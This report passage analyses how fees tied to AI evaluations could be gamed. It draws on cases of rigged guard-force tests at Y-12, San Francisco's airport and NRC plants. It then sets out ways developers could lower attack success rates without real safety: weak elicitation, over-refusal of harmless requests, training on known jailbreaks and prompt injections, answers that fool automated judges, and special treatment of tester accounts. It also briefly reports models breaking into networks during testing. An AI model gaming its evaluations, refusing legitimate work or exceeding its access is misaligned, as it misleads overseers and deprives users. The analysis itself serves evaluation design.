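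AISI is working on a more useful standard, based on whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as its budget grows. A contract could require the developer to keep increasing the budget until the results level off. But results can level off early because the model has poor tools. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the model's score, so there may be no obvious place to stop before the test becomes very expensive.

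A buyer could also cut the fee when an outside tester finds a higher rate than the developer reported. Suppose the penalty is $1 million for each percentage point of difference. A developer that reports 30% for a model with a true rate of 60% would lose $30 million if the tester found the true rate. But if the tester has only a week and reaches 35%, the developer loses $5 million. Reporting the lower rate saves it $10 million on safeguards, so it still gains $5 million. The penalty also gives the developer a reason to limit the tester's access, unless the buyer controls that access.

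Officials could also judge the quality of elicitation themselves, under the award-fee contracts that governments already use for work without objective targets. They could start from existing standards. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes STREAM, which lists what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a protocol for elicitation experiments. A developer could meet a disclosure standard by documenting mediocre testing well, so officials would need enough expertise to judge the testing itself.

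Better elicitation would let the buyer use the capability score to decide which protections the model needs. It wouldn't resolve the sign problem, because even a perfectly accurate score doesn't measure how well the developer has protected the model.

### The existing cost of a high score

Developers already use capability evaluations to decide on protections, so a high score can be expensive even without a fee. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and has built safeguards to match. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a yellow zone, where developers must strengthen their protections and control how they release a model, and a red zone, where they must suspend development, deployment or both until they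 have dealt with the risk.

The laboratory placed none of the 18 models it evaluated in the red zone, but in biology and chemistry it could not rule out that most of them belonged in the yellow zone. When the evidence is this uncertain, a developer that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards can interpret a borderline result in its own favour without falsifying anything.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6 is some evidence that developers will accept costly classifications. Its work on gpt-oss also went well beyond testing the released version. But the results helped to justify the release, and both the researchers who produced them and the group that reviewed them worked for OpenAI. The conclusion is more credible because the company sought feedback from METR and ran additional tests with SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological risks.

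If the fee fell as the dangerous-capability score rose, the developer would have another reason to test weakly. The buyer could weaken the incentive by reimbursing the cost of the safeguards that a high score requires under a cost-plus contract. The developer would still lose money from a delayed release and from any customers who left because the safeguards interfered with their work.

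## Security contractors graded by mock attacks

A weak test can make a dangerous AI model look harmless. Similarly, a mock attack makes a guard force look good if the attack is weak or the guards know it is coming. Governments that hire private guards have faced this problem for decades. Real attacks are too rare to show how good the guards are, so officials stage mock ones. Government inspectors have closely examined two American cases, one at a nuclear weapons plant and one at an airport.

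### Four wins at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE). Its guards work for a private contractor. In a live exercise, they defend the site against mock attackers, and laser gear registers simulated fatal shots. Each exercise cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so Y-12 ran computer simulations of attacks and used live exercises to check selected results.

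On 26 June 2003 the guards, who worked for Wackenhut Services, faced four scenarios. Simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. DOE's site manager became suspicious, began an inquiry and then asked the inspector general for help. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2004) reports that two guards due to take part had watched the simulations of all four scenarios the day before. The order of the attacks was supposed to be secret, but a defender who had seen the simulations could recognise each scenario as it began and know which target to protect, Richardson told Congress on the inspector general's behalf (*Statement of Herbert Richardson*, 2004).

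Both guards denied that the preview had affected what they did or what they told others, and the inspectors did not prove otherwise. The inspectors concluded that the preview could have changed the outcome and that nobody should rely on the results. The four wins alone would have been much weaker evidence that the test was compromised, since one purpose of a live test is to find out whether the simulation is right.

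The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several alleged that contractor managers had leaked test details since the mid-1980s, including before reviews by DOE headquarters. They and other witnesses described many ways to improve a result:

- Managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would approach, what they were after and whether they would create a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly had about three weeks to plan for an attack whose target and exact number of attackers they knew.
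- A guard followed the mock attackers while they toured the site to prepare.
- Guards parked trucks where they would be useful as barricades.
- Managers swapped in the best-prepared guards and kept others armed on stand-by, which could add six or seven people to the normal shift.
- Guards disabled their laser gear by removing the batteries, putting them in backwards or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

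The inspectors found this testimony credible and compelling, but they had no documents to support or refute it. Witnesses named two Wackenhut employees, who both denied leaking anything. A Wackenhut official acknowledged that past tests had used stand-by guards, and the company said it had since changed its procedures. Wackenhut took over only in January 2000, so if the older allegations are true, the practices continued through several changes of contractor.

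The two employees also said that a guard might mistake ordinary training for a leak, because Wackenhut trained its guards to defend the site's most vulnerable places and the tests targeted the same places. A buyer wants this kind of training, since a real attacker would probably choose those places too. But if guards rehearse defending one wall because they know tomorrow's mock attack will come over it, the rehearsal raises their score and does little for security.

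Test results affected Wackenhut's fee only indirectly. The June exercise was meant to supply data for the site's security plan. The contract required a day-to-day programme that achieved the necessary level of protection, and DOE used an evaluation plan to decide the award fee. Wackenhut also had to meet all DOE regulations to receive the full amount it had earned. The inspectors recommended that officials consider their findings when setting the fee, but did not suggest an amount. Y-12 is therefore good evidence of how guards can spoil a test, but only weak evidence that the fee motivated them to do it.

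Wackenhut's staff also helped to plan the tests in detail, and the inspectors called for stronger barriers between the planners and the guards. DOE managers accepted the recommendations. After a security breach at Y-12 in July 2012, the department inspected the guard force again. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) examines another leak that the department had to deal with during that inspection, in which guards had obtained the questions for a written test. Associated Press' *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports that the questions had circulated widely and the inspector general thought similar leaks might have gone undiscovered at other sites.

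### Covert testers at San Francisco's airport

In October 2002 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency in charge of airport security, hired Covenant Aviation Security to screen passengers at San Francisco International Airport. The airport was one of five in a pilot of private screening. Undercover testers from TSA's internal affairs office and from the inspector general of its parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), then tried to get past the checkpoints.

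The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) confirms that TSA and Covenant officials compromised these tests between August 2003 and May 2004. Staff followed the testers through the airport on foot and on surveillance cameras. Control room staff then told checkpoint staff where the testers were and what they looked like. The report's chronology lists four rounds of covert testing in that period.

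The descriptions stopped in May 2004, when a Covenant employee in the control room refused to pass them on and urged the company to intervene. Covenant then ordered its staff to stop and got TSA's local managers to agree. But until January 2005, the control room still told checkpoint supervisors whenever a round of testing began. In November 2004, 15 months after the compromised tests began, a Covenant screener complained about the warnings in a letter. The screener also alleged that TSA officials had played down serious security breaches. The inspectors found one breach that the airport should have reported to headquarters but didn't, and no evidence of a deliberate cover-up.

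TSA's managers at the airport said that if anyone had broadcast descriptions, Covenant's employees had done it on their own. But Covenant's staff gave the inspectors evidence that a TSA manager had ordered it. The inspectors held both managements responsible and referred TSA's part to their investigations office.

TSA's managers gave a more respectable reason for first announcing tests, saying they wanted the control room ready to react to the next security breach. In February 2003 a breach had emptied the airport's largest terminal, at an estimated cost of $800,000, and later that month television journalists ran their own unauthorised tests. Announced tests let staff practise following a suspect from camera to camera, which is useful in an emergency, but they don't show whether staff would notice a real attacker without warning.

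Covenant had a lot of business at stake. Its cost-reimbursement contract for San Francisco was worth about $79 million for the year from November 2004, including a possible award fee, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. But TSA didn't put the award-fee process into effect until February and March 2005, after the compromised tests, so the fee probably doesn't explain the warnings.

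In April 2006 a senior TSA official sent an email headed "Notice of Possible Security Test", and the DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) later confirmed that TSA officials had compromised covert testing. A bad result would have embarrassed TSA's managers as well as the contractor. Officials who supervise an AI developer might likewise prefer a good score to an accurate one, so hiring a tester from the buyer's side does not by itself make the test independent.

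Covenant kept its work at the airport despite the scandal. On 2 November 2006, a week after the date of the inspectors' report, TSA (2006) announced that the company had won the next contract in open competition. The contract was worth about $314 million if TSA took up every option.

GAO describes a draft TSA plan for future award fees that would not have paid contractors for success in covert tests. One of its 14 measures required that every screener who failed such a test receive at least three hours of extra training. Under that measure, advance warning of a test would save the contractor a few hours of training but would not earn it a higher fee. The contractor would still have had a reason to keep local officials happy, because another measure was a rating by TSA's director at the airport.

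### Guards and attackers from the same company

Like an AI red-team test, a mock attack measures the attackers' skill as well as the defenders'. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, learned this when it reviewed its exercises after September 2001. Until then, the mock attackers at a plant could include the plant's own guards. In pilot exercises, staff saw that the attackers did not always perform as well as a credible enemy would.

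The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) describes the search for better mock attackers. The industry resisted a single national team because, with practice, the team might become more dangerous than the "design basis threat", the attack that a plant must be able to defeat. The objection was fair, since a plant should not fail for losing to attackers it was never required to beat. But the companies being tested also had an interest in keeping the attackers from getting too good.

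The NRC would have had to hire about 40 people to run its own team, and it wanted the attackers ready by October 2004. It let the industry supply them, and the NRC set standards for their training. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, gave the job to the Wackenhut Corporation, whose guards protected about half of the country's nuclear plants. Wackenhut was also the parent of the company in the Y-12 report, which had come out five months earlier.

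The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this "a blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut's attackers could go easy on Wackenhut's guards. An NRC official also wondered whether the attackers would be more aggressive at competitors' sites, which would make Wackenhut look better. Wackenhut replied that any security company would face the same suspicion, since one firm or another guarded each plant. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* acknowledged a perceived conflict but presented the company's experience of guarding plants as an advantage.

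At the NRC's request, the industry made three promises. The manager of the attackers would report to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of its nuclear guard business. The team would include guards from other companies, who came to make up about a third of it. No attacker would take part in an exercise at their home plant. The NRC could check the last two promises against the team's roster, but the industry's security director admitted that he had to take the chief executive's word for the first. All three were voluntary, and the NRC could not enforce them.

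The NRC's control of the exercises probably did more to protect them. Its inspectors chose the targets, approved the attack plans and decided the result, while NRC contractors followed the attackers throughout. They also knew how long a guard should take to get from one post to another, so an unusually quick response would look suspicious. One commissioner argued that the old system, in which a plant's own guards could play the attackers, had a more obvious conflict of interest.

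The inspector general's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of a leak. They thought the NRC's measures were probably enough to detect irregularities, but said nobody could guarantee complete separation between Wackenhut's guards and its attackers. In March 2006 the executive responsible for running the attackers and keeping them separate from the guards moved to an operations job elsewhere in the company.

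The exercise dates were harder to protect than the attack plans. Plants received ten weeks' notice, for safety and logistics. One plant official tried to learn a date before that notice, and an employee on loan to the industry's lobbying group may have supplied the date. The NRC had also given two of its contractors a three-year schedule, although the inspector general saw no operational need for this.

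In June 2003 DOE offered to provide the mock attackers, but NRC staff left the offer out of the written options they gave the commissioners. Accepting it would not necessarily have kept Wackenhut out, because DOE would probably have hired the attackers from Wackenhut Services, the subsidiary that guarded Y-12. That subsidiary did not guard any power plants, so the conflict of interest would have been smaller. Wackenhut kept coming up because so few companies had the necessary experience.

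The NRC plans to phase out its own drills by 2028 and observe drills led by the plants instead, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). NRC staff had also proposed letting plants write the attack scenarios, subject to approval, and cutting annual inspection time from 287 hours to between 149 and 170, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

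The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, argues that replacing the pass-or-fail test with a training exercise will greatly reduce concerns about conflicts of interest, according to Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report. Edward Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compares the planned drills to professional wrestling. The NRC is right that plants will have less reason to arrange a good result if they have less to lose from a bad one, but it will also learn less about which plants are weak. NRC staff report in a paper that inspectors still find deficiencies in these exercises, despite many earlier rounds.

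### The defence on an ordinary day

Suppose guards on an ordinary shift would stop half of all attacks, but 90% if they knew the target in advance. A leak would then raise their chance of winning all four scenarios in an exercise from about 6% to about 66%. If every exercise leaked, repeating it would only give a more precise measure of how well the guards perform when forewarned.

Adding guards only for the test is also far cheaper. Keeping six extra guards on duty around the clock for a year takes 52,560 hours of work, while keeping them for one eight-hour shift takes 48. If the fee depended on the exercise, the contractor would earn the same either way.

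Under Wackenhut's new procedure at Y-12, the organisers of an exercise recorded where the guards were at a given moment and started the exercise with people in those positions, which made it harder to slip in a stand-by squad. The procedure did nothing about leaks of the target, and the June 2003 preview happened after Wackenhut had introduced the procedure.

A live exercise at a nuclear site can't be a complete surprise, because the guards carry real weapons. In the NRC's exercises, each post had two guards, one on duty and one taking part, so the guards being tested were not protecting the plant that day. Unless the regulator picks the participants, the plant has a strong incentive to choose its best guards.

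Mock attacks at airports can come closer to being a surprise. *New TSA Report* (Schneier 2007) quotes press coverage of a classified report which found that San Francisco's screeners, who were tested several times a day, caught about 80% of fake bombs. By 2007 TSA was running covert tests every day at every checkpoint. Screeners who are tested that often learn little from a warning that a test is coming, though a description of the tester would still help them cheat.

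TSA's draft fee plan included a measure that needed no tester. Software inserts images of weapons and bombs into the X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Supervisors can't follow these images through the terminal on camera, as they could a tester. Because a screener could score perfectly by flagging every bag, the plan also counted false alarms. But the measure covers only how well screeners read X-rays, so a contractor paid mainly on that score could neglect passenger searches.

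## Red-team attack success rates as a basis for fees

A red-team test, which is a mock attack on an AI system, has a clear advantage over a dangerous-capability evaluation as a basis for a fee, because it is obvious which way the score should go. Other things being equal, a system that resists more attacks is safer. But a developer can lower the attack success rate by changing the system, the test or the scoring, and only some of these changes make people safer.

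### Goals, effort, counting and judging

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They point out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals achieved, not attacks that work. Four choices determine it:

- The goals are the forbidden things that testers try to get the system to do, such as helping to build a phishing website.
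- The permitted effort covers how many tries the testers get, what they know about the system and which tools they may use.
- The rule for combining attempts turns many tries at a goal into one result. Testers might count a goal as achieved if any try works, or they might score only one try.
- The judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success.

The rule for combining attempts can greatly change the reported success rate. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, and testers make it 392 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack method achieved 89% of its goals, compared with 31% for an established method. But the new method had 392 tries at each goal, while the established method had only one scored answer. Chouldechova and colleagues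 liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They reran part of the experiment and found that the gain came from allowing many varied tries and counting a goal as achieved if any of them succeeded.

They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, by asking it 160 supposedly harmful questions, undisguised, 50 times each. They used a setting that makes the answers vary widely, and got at least one answer judged successful for 83% of the questions. In an earlier study with a similar judge, the best of 17 purpose-built attacks reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

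However, the 83% exaggerates how dangerous the model was, because many of the 160 questions are fairly harmless. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were fine. A developer whose fee depended on this list could earn more by making its system refuse to discuss dating apps.

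### When the judge is wrong

People can judge a few hundred answers, but tests with many thousands usually rely on another language model. Suppose the true rate is α, and the judge catches a share t of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share w of the safe ones. If the testers score one answer per goal, the measured rate is, on average,

tα + w(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which Systems A and B both have a true attack success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the measured rates are 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. These rates imply that the judge catches 76% of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, while it catches 90% of B's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones. If a contract cut the fee by $1 million for each percentage point of measured attack success, A's developer would receive $14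 million more than B's for an equally safe system.

The choice of judge can change which of two systems appears safer. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a judge based on simple rules put the success rate of an attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a language model did the judging, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. In one comparison, the attack that looked most effective became the least effective after a correction for false alarms. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

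These results probably understate how accurate automated judges would be in an ordinary test. The researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But a contract would base its fees on success rates calculated from flagged answers, and people considered only about 22% of the flagged answers in this dataset harmful.

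A buyer who knows t and w can correct the measured rate by subtracting w and dividing by t − w. This gives the right answer, 0.5, for both A and B. But the error rates are hard to know. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight open models using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The tests were for MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI tests. On a calibration set of 859 answers, most of them labelled by one person, the benchmark's automated judge missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

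Across the whole benchmark, the judge flagged 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks. Correcting that figure with the published error rates gives a true rate of about −42%, which is impossible. At least one of the error rates must therefore have been very different from the published figure on the benchmark's own answers. A buyer can't measure a judge's errors once and assume they will stay the same for other systems and attacks. Maple and colleagues say that people shouldn't treat their absolute rates as precise. They think the judge was stable enough to grade systems relative to one another, but acknowledge that its errors may not cancel out in every comparison.

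### More tests reduce only the noise

With 1,000 independent attack goals and a true success rate of 5%, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is about 0.7 percentage points. With 4,000 goals, it falls to about 0.35. If the fee changes by $1 million per percentage point, the larger test reduces the typical chance variation in the fee from about $700,000 to $350,000. Testing more goals would not remove the 14-point difference between A and B.

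This works only if the goals are independent. The MLCommons benchmark applies many attacks to only 24 underlying requests for each type of harm, so its results are noisier than if each answer came from a separate request. A buyer can fix that by writing more requests.

If t and w stay fixed, a judge's errors make the fee less sensitive to the true success rate but don't otherwise distort the developer's incentives. For both A and B, t − w is 0.6, so lowering the true rate by one point lowers the measured rate by 0.6 points. The buyer could compensate with a higher fee rate. The errors distort incentives when the developer can change them, for example by changing how its system words its answers. The developer can also influence which requests the system refuses, which attacks it has prepared for, how hard the testers try and which version of the system they attack.

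### Refusing more harmless requests

The simplest way for a model to resist attacks is to refuse more requests of every kind. Researchers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model trained to refuse more harmful requests may also refuse this one because it contains the word "kill".

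In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing the model's test results, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cyber-related tests in its programming tool. Anthropic also reported that the model refused more legitimate requests, which an attack success rate would not have measured.

Over-refusal probably raises real safety a little, because some of the extra refusals stop real attackers, but it also prevents the buyer from getting some work done. In cybersecurity, it can even make the public less safe, because people who look for flaws to repair them ask many of the same questions as attackers. If the system refuses to help them, some flaws will stay open for longer.

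A developer could also train a system to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse any prompt written that way, even a harmless one. Maple and colleagues raise this possibility because three of the five large models they tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain language. The models may instead have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge the answers. The data don't show which explanation is right, and a fee based on the success rate would reward the developer equally in all three cases.

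A developer can make a model safe without much over-refusal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each safe answer used in training into a statement of refusal and the reason for it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to over-refusal. Better training examples might therefore reduce over-refusal, but a developer paid only to resist attacks has little reason to write them.

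A buyer can detect over-refusal by including in the test harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. The buyer could then at least see, for example, that a new filter that cut the attack success rate from 8% to 4% also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Some of the harmless requests should be in the style of known jailbreaks, to show whether the system is refusing because of the style or the content. MLCommons says it may test these two kinds of refusal separately in future.

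### Training on known attacks

If the developer has last year's attacks, it can train the system to refuse them. This improves safety somewhat, because real attackers also use attacks that are already public, but the measured rate will usually improve much more. Suppose a fifth of real attacks resemble those in the test, and every kind of attack initially succeeds 10% of the time. If training cuts the success rate of the familiar attacks to 1% and leaves the others unchanged, the measured rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the rate for real attacks falls only to 8.2%.

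Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safety filters, which are separate models that screen requests before they reach the main one, on prompts from public collections and on 145 prompts that were new for the study. The filter with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop in accuracy, 6.5 percentage points.

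Young suspects that the filters' training data included the public prompts. That is plausible, but the new prompts also used different approaches from many of the old ones and may have been harder. The study therefore shows that a score on public prompts can be a very poor guide to how a filter will perform on others, but not how much of the drop comes from familiarity. A small drop doesn't prove that a filter is good, since a filter that is mediocre on both sets would also have one.

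The buyer can check for this problem by running familiar and fresh attacks in the same test, preferably with the same goals and similar difficulty. If 1% of the familiar attacks succeed and 10% of the fresh ones do, the developer has probably prepared for the test. The fresh rate is the better basis for a fee. Attackers who adapt to a system's answers are a harder test, and Young cites work in which such attackers succeeded almost every time against leading models.

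MLCommons keeps its attacks secret for this reason. However, it built them from harmful requests in its public practice set, so a developer could have trained on the requests without seeing the attacks. The consortium plans to draw the requests from its private set for the next version.

### Answers that the judge misreads

A system can also score well by giving harmful answers that the judge mistakes for safe ones. A developer could cause this unintentionally by training the system with an automated judge like the one in the contract, because the training will favour any answer the judge rates as safe, even if it is harmful.

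Style affects judges enough to make this a serious concern. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 study by Hongyu Chen and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that measured success rates fall as answers get longer. Adding words to the end of a harmful answer would rarely make it harmless, so they suspect that the judges' error rates vary with length. A developer paid for a low success rate might discover that longer answers earn more, without knowing why.

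A safe system can also score badly because of how its answers sound. Some models respond to harmful requests with deceptive answers that sound dangerous, and a judge can mistake these for successful attacks. If the answers are useless to the attacker, the developer would lose money even though the defence worked.

If the developer changes only the wording, the model is no safer. It becomes less safe if the new wording helps harmful answers pass the test and the developer, reassured by a good score, stops looking for the flaws that cause them.

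To detect this, people have to check a random sample of the answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers, all correctly, for a rate of 5%. People then check 200 of the other 950 and find six harmful ones. That suggests the judge missed about 28 harmful answers and the true rate is nearly 8%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't include such a check, because most of the passed answers would have been obvious refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. A buyer with millions of dollars at stake could afford to have someone read 200 answers. The buyer would have to repeat the check for each system and each new version, since a developer can change its system's style at any time.

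### A smaller or narrower test

Before the test starts, the developer can negotiate how many tries the attackers get and which parts of the system they may attack. Recent prompt injection results for Anthropic's models show how much this could be worth. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a test by Gray Swan, a security company. VentureBeat summarises the figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes those for Opus 5.

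| Model and setting | Success with one try | Success with more tries |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10, 63% with 100 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% with 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% with 200 |
| Opus 5, indirect prompt injection test | 0.2% | 2.0% with 15 |

Extra safeguards reduced the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 to 57.1%. The rows come from different tests, so they don't show how much the models improved between versions.

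The invented contract pays $1 million for every percentage point by which the attack success rate falls below 10%. The developer would earn $5.3 million for Opus 4.5 if attackers had one try and nothing if they had ten. It would earn the full $10 million for Opus 4.6 if the test covered only the coding environment and nothing if it covered only the graphical interface. The choice of test would not change how safe either model was, unless the developer used a good result to justify deploying the model where nobody had tested it.

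A buyer can't reliably calculate an attack's success rate over many tries from its success rate on one. If every attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success on each try, about 99% would have succeeded within 100 tries, but only 63% did. Some goals are evidently much harder to achieve than others. The buyer therefore has to ask for actual results at several numbers of tries, and compare what the test covered with how its staff will use the system.

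A narrow test can be legitimate. The MLCommons benchmark covers only single text messages, not longer conversations or systems that use tools. That makes it easier to run and interpret, but it would be a poor basis for the fee on a system that browses the web. Anthropic tests browsing separately, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios are a fair sample, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

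As with capability tests, the right number of tries depends on the attacker. If an online service suspends accounts after a few attempts, its developer could reasonably argue that the red team should get only a few tries. But the developer would have the same incentive to argue this if attackers could keep trying.

### Different treatment for testers

A developer that knew which accounts belonged to the testers could do what Volkswagen did in emissions tests and give those accounts stricter filters or closer monitoring. Ordinary users would be no safer, and might be less safe if the developer spent less on protecting them because the test result was good.

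Systems already behave differently depending on where people use them, for innocent reasons. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its public chat service, than when testers used the model directly without a system prompt (a set of standing instructions, which on claude.ai includes safety instructions). Both results are accurate, but a developer paid for a low attack success rate would want the contract to use the claude.ai result. If the buyer's staff then used the model without those instructions, that result would overstate how well protected they were.

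The difference between test and real conditions can also make a system look worse than it is. *Coin Flip* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful requests to judge often led to account suspensions. If a developer exempts testers from suspension so that they can finish their work, the testers face a weaker defence than a real attacker would.

A buyer can check whether the developer treats official test accounts differently by running the same attacks from ordinary accounts that the developer doesn't know about. If the attacks achieve 2% of 500 goals from the official accounts and 8% of 500 from the ordinary ones, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The developer may suspend some of the ordinary accounts during the test, and the buyer should record those suspensions as part of the defence instead of discarding the attempts.

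### What fresh attackers can do

All five of these methods are easier if the developer knows or controls the test. If the buyer decides the rules and chooses new attackers each time, the developer has fewer ways to prepare for those particular attackers. Its best option is more likely to be a defence that also works against attackers nobody has thought of. The measure would then be much closer to congruence than a capability score is.

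The score can also reflect real progress. On the indirect prompt injection test, the chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to Schneier on Security. It was 16.5% for the most robust model from another developer and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons come from Anthropic's system card, and the company had a commercial reason to publish a test on which it did well. But attackers got the same number of tries against each model, which isn't true of many published comparisons. Anthropic also reported low over-refusal for Opus 5, so it probably didn't get this result just by making the model refuse everything.

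Using new attackers each year adds noise, because some will be more skilled than others, and makes it hard to tell whether a system has improved. Attacks increased the share of unsafe answers by an average of 19.8 percentage points in an earlier version of MLCommons' benchmark and 7.57 in the latest one. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

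One solution is to have the same attackers also test a reference system. MLCommons grades each model mainly by dividing its rate of unsafe answers by that of a fixed reference model. Suppose that in the first year attackers succeed on 10% of goals against the reference and 5% against the developer's system. In the second year, better attackers succeed on 20% and 8%. The developer's raw rate rises, but its rate relative to the reference falls from 50% to 40%. A fee based on the relative rate would reflect the improvement and protect the developer from much of the noise. It would not correct for a judge that makes different errors on the two systems.

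MLCommons also reports a "resilience gap", which is how much more often a model gives unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. The gap is useful for research but would be a bad basis for a fee. A system that gives unsafe answers to 2% of plain requests and 12% of jailbreaks has a gap of 10 points, while one that gives them to 20% of both has no gap. Paying for a small gap would reward the developer of the worse system, and a developer could shrink its gap by making its system less safe on plain requests.

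Fresh attackers can't remove every distortion. They might still use a judge that the developer has learned to satisfy, and they won't notice over-refusal unless someone asks them to test for it. Good attackers are also scarce, and may hope to work for the developer later. But these problems are narrower than those of a capability score.

### What a low rate leaves out

An attack success rate normally counts each success equally, however much harm it could do. Under MLCommons' rules for most types of harm, an answer is unsafe if it gives the user real help with the harmful act or treats the act as acceptable. An answer that approves of a crime without explaining how to commit it therefore counts as much as one that provides working instructions.

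The benchmark also weights eleven types of harm equally. Under attack, the models gave unsafe answers to 22.66% of requests about intellectual property and 17.85% of requests about weapons that kill indiscriminately. If a developer's system matched these averages, eliminating every intellectual-property failure would lower its overall rate by about 2.1 percentage points, and eliminating every weapons failure would lower it by about 1.6. At $1 million per point, the developer would earn about $440,000 more for fixing the intellectual-property failures, which would probably also be easier to fix.

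A buyer could give weapons failures more weight, but would have to decide how much worse they are than other failures and put that number in the contract. The buyer would also need reliable results for each type of harm. MLCommons withholds those results for individual models because it can't yet report margins of error that include the judge's mistakes.

The rate also doesn't measure how many people will attack the system. If a single try has a 0.2% chance of success, 1,000 tries a month will produce about two successes and a million will produce about 2,000. A developer that doubles its users may face many more attacks and cause more harm, even if the attack success rate falls. The harm also depends on what happens after an attack succeeds, such as whether the developer notices and how quickly it responds.

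Sorelle Friedler and colleagues observed a large public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 and reviewed the research. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Friedler's group concluded that red-teaming can't effectively assess the harms that arise when people use AI in real social settings. A crowd of volunteers can find surprising flaws, but because each of them is trying to make the system misbehave, they are unlikely to discover what happens when an ordinary user trusts a wrong answer about their medicine.

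Other failures also happen without a malicious user. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks during testing without being attacked, so even an attack success rate of zero would not have ruled out those break-ins.

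## Injury counts and safety bonuses

A buyer worried about failures that no test anticipates could instead count actual harmful events, as public databases already do for AI incidents. Employers have counted workplace injuries for much longer, and some buyers have paid contractors bonuses for low counts.

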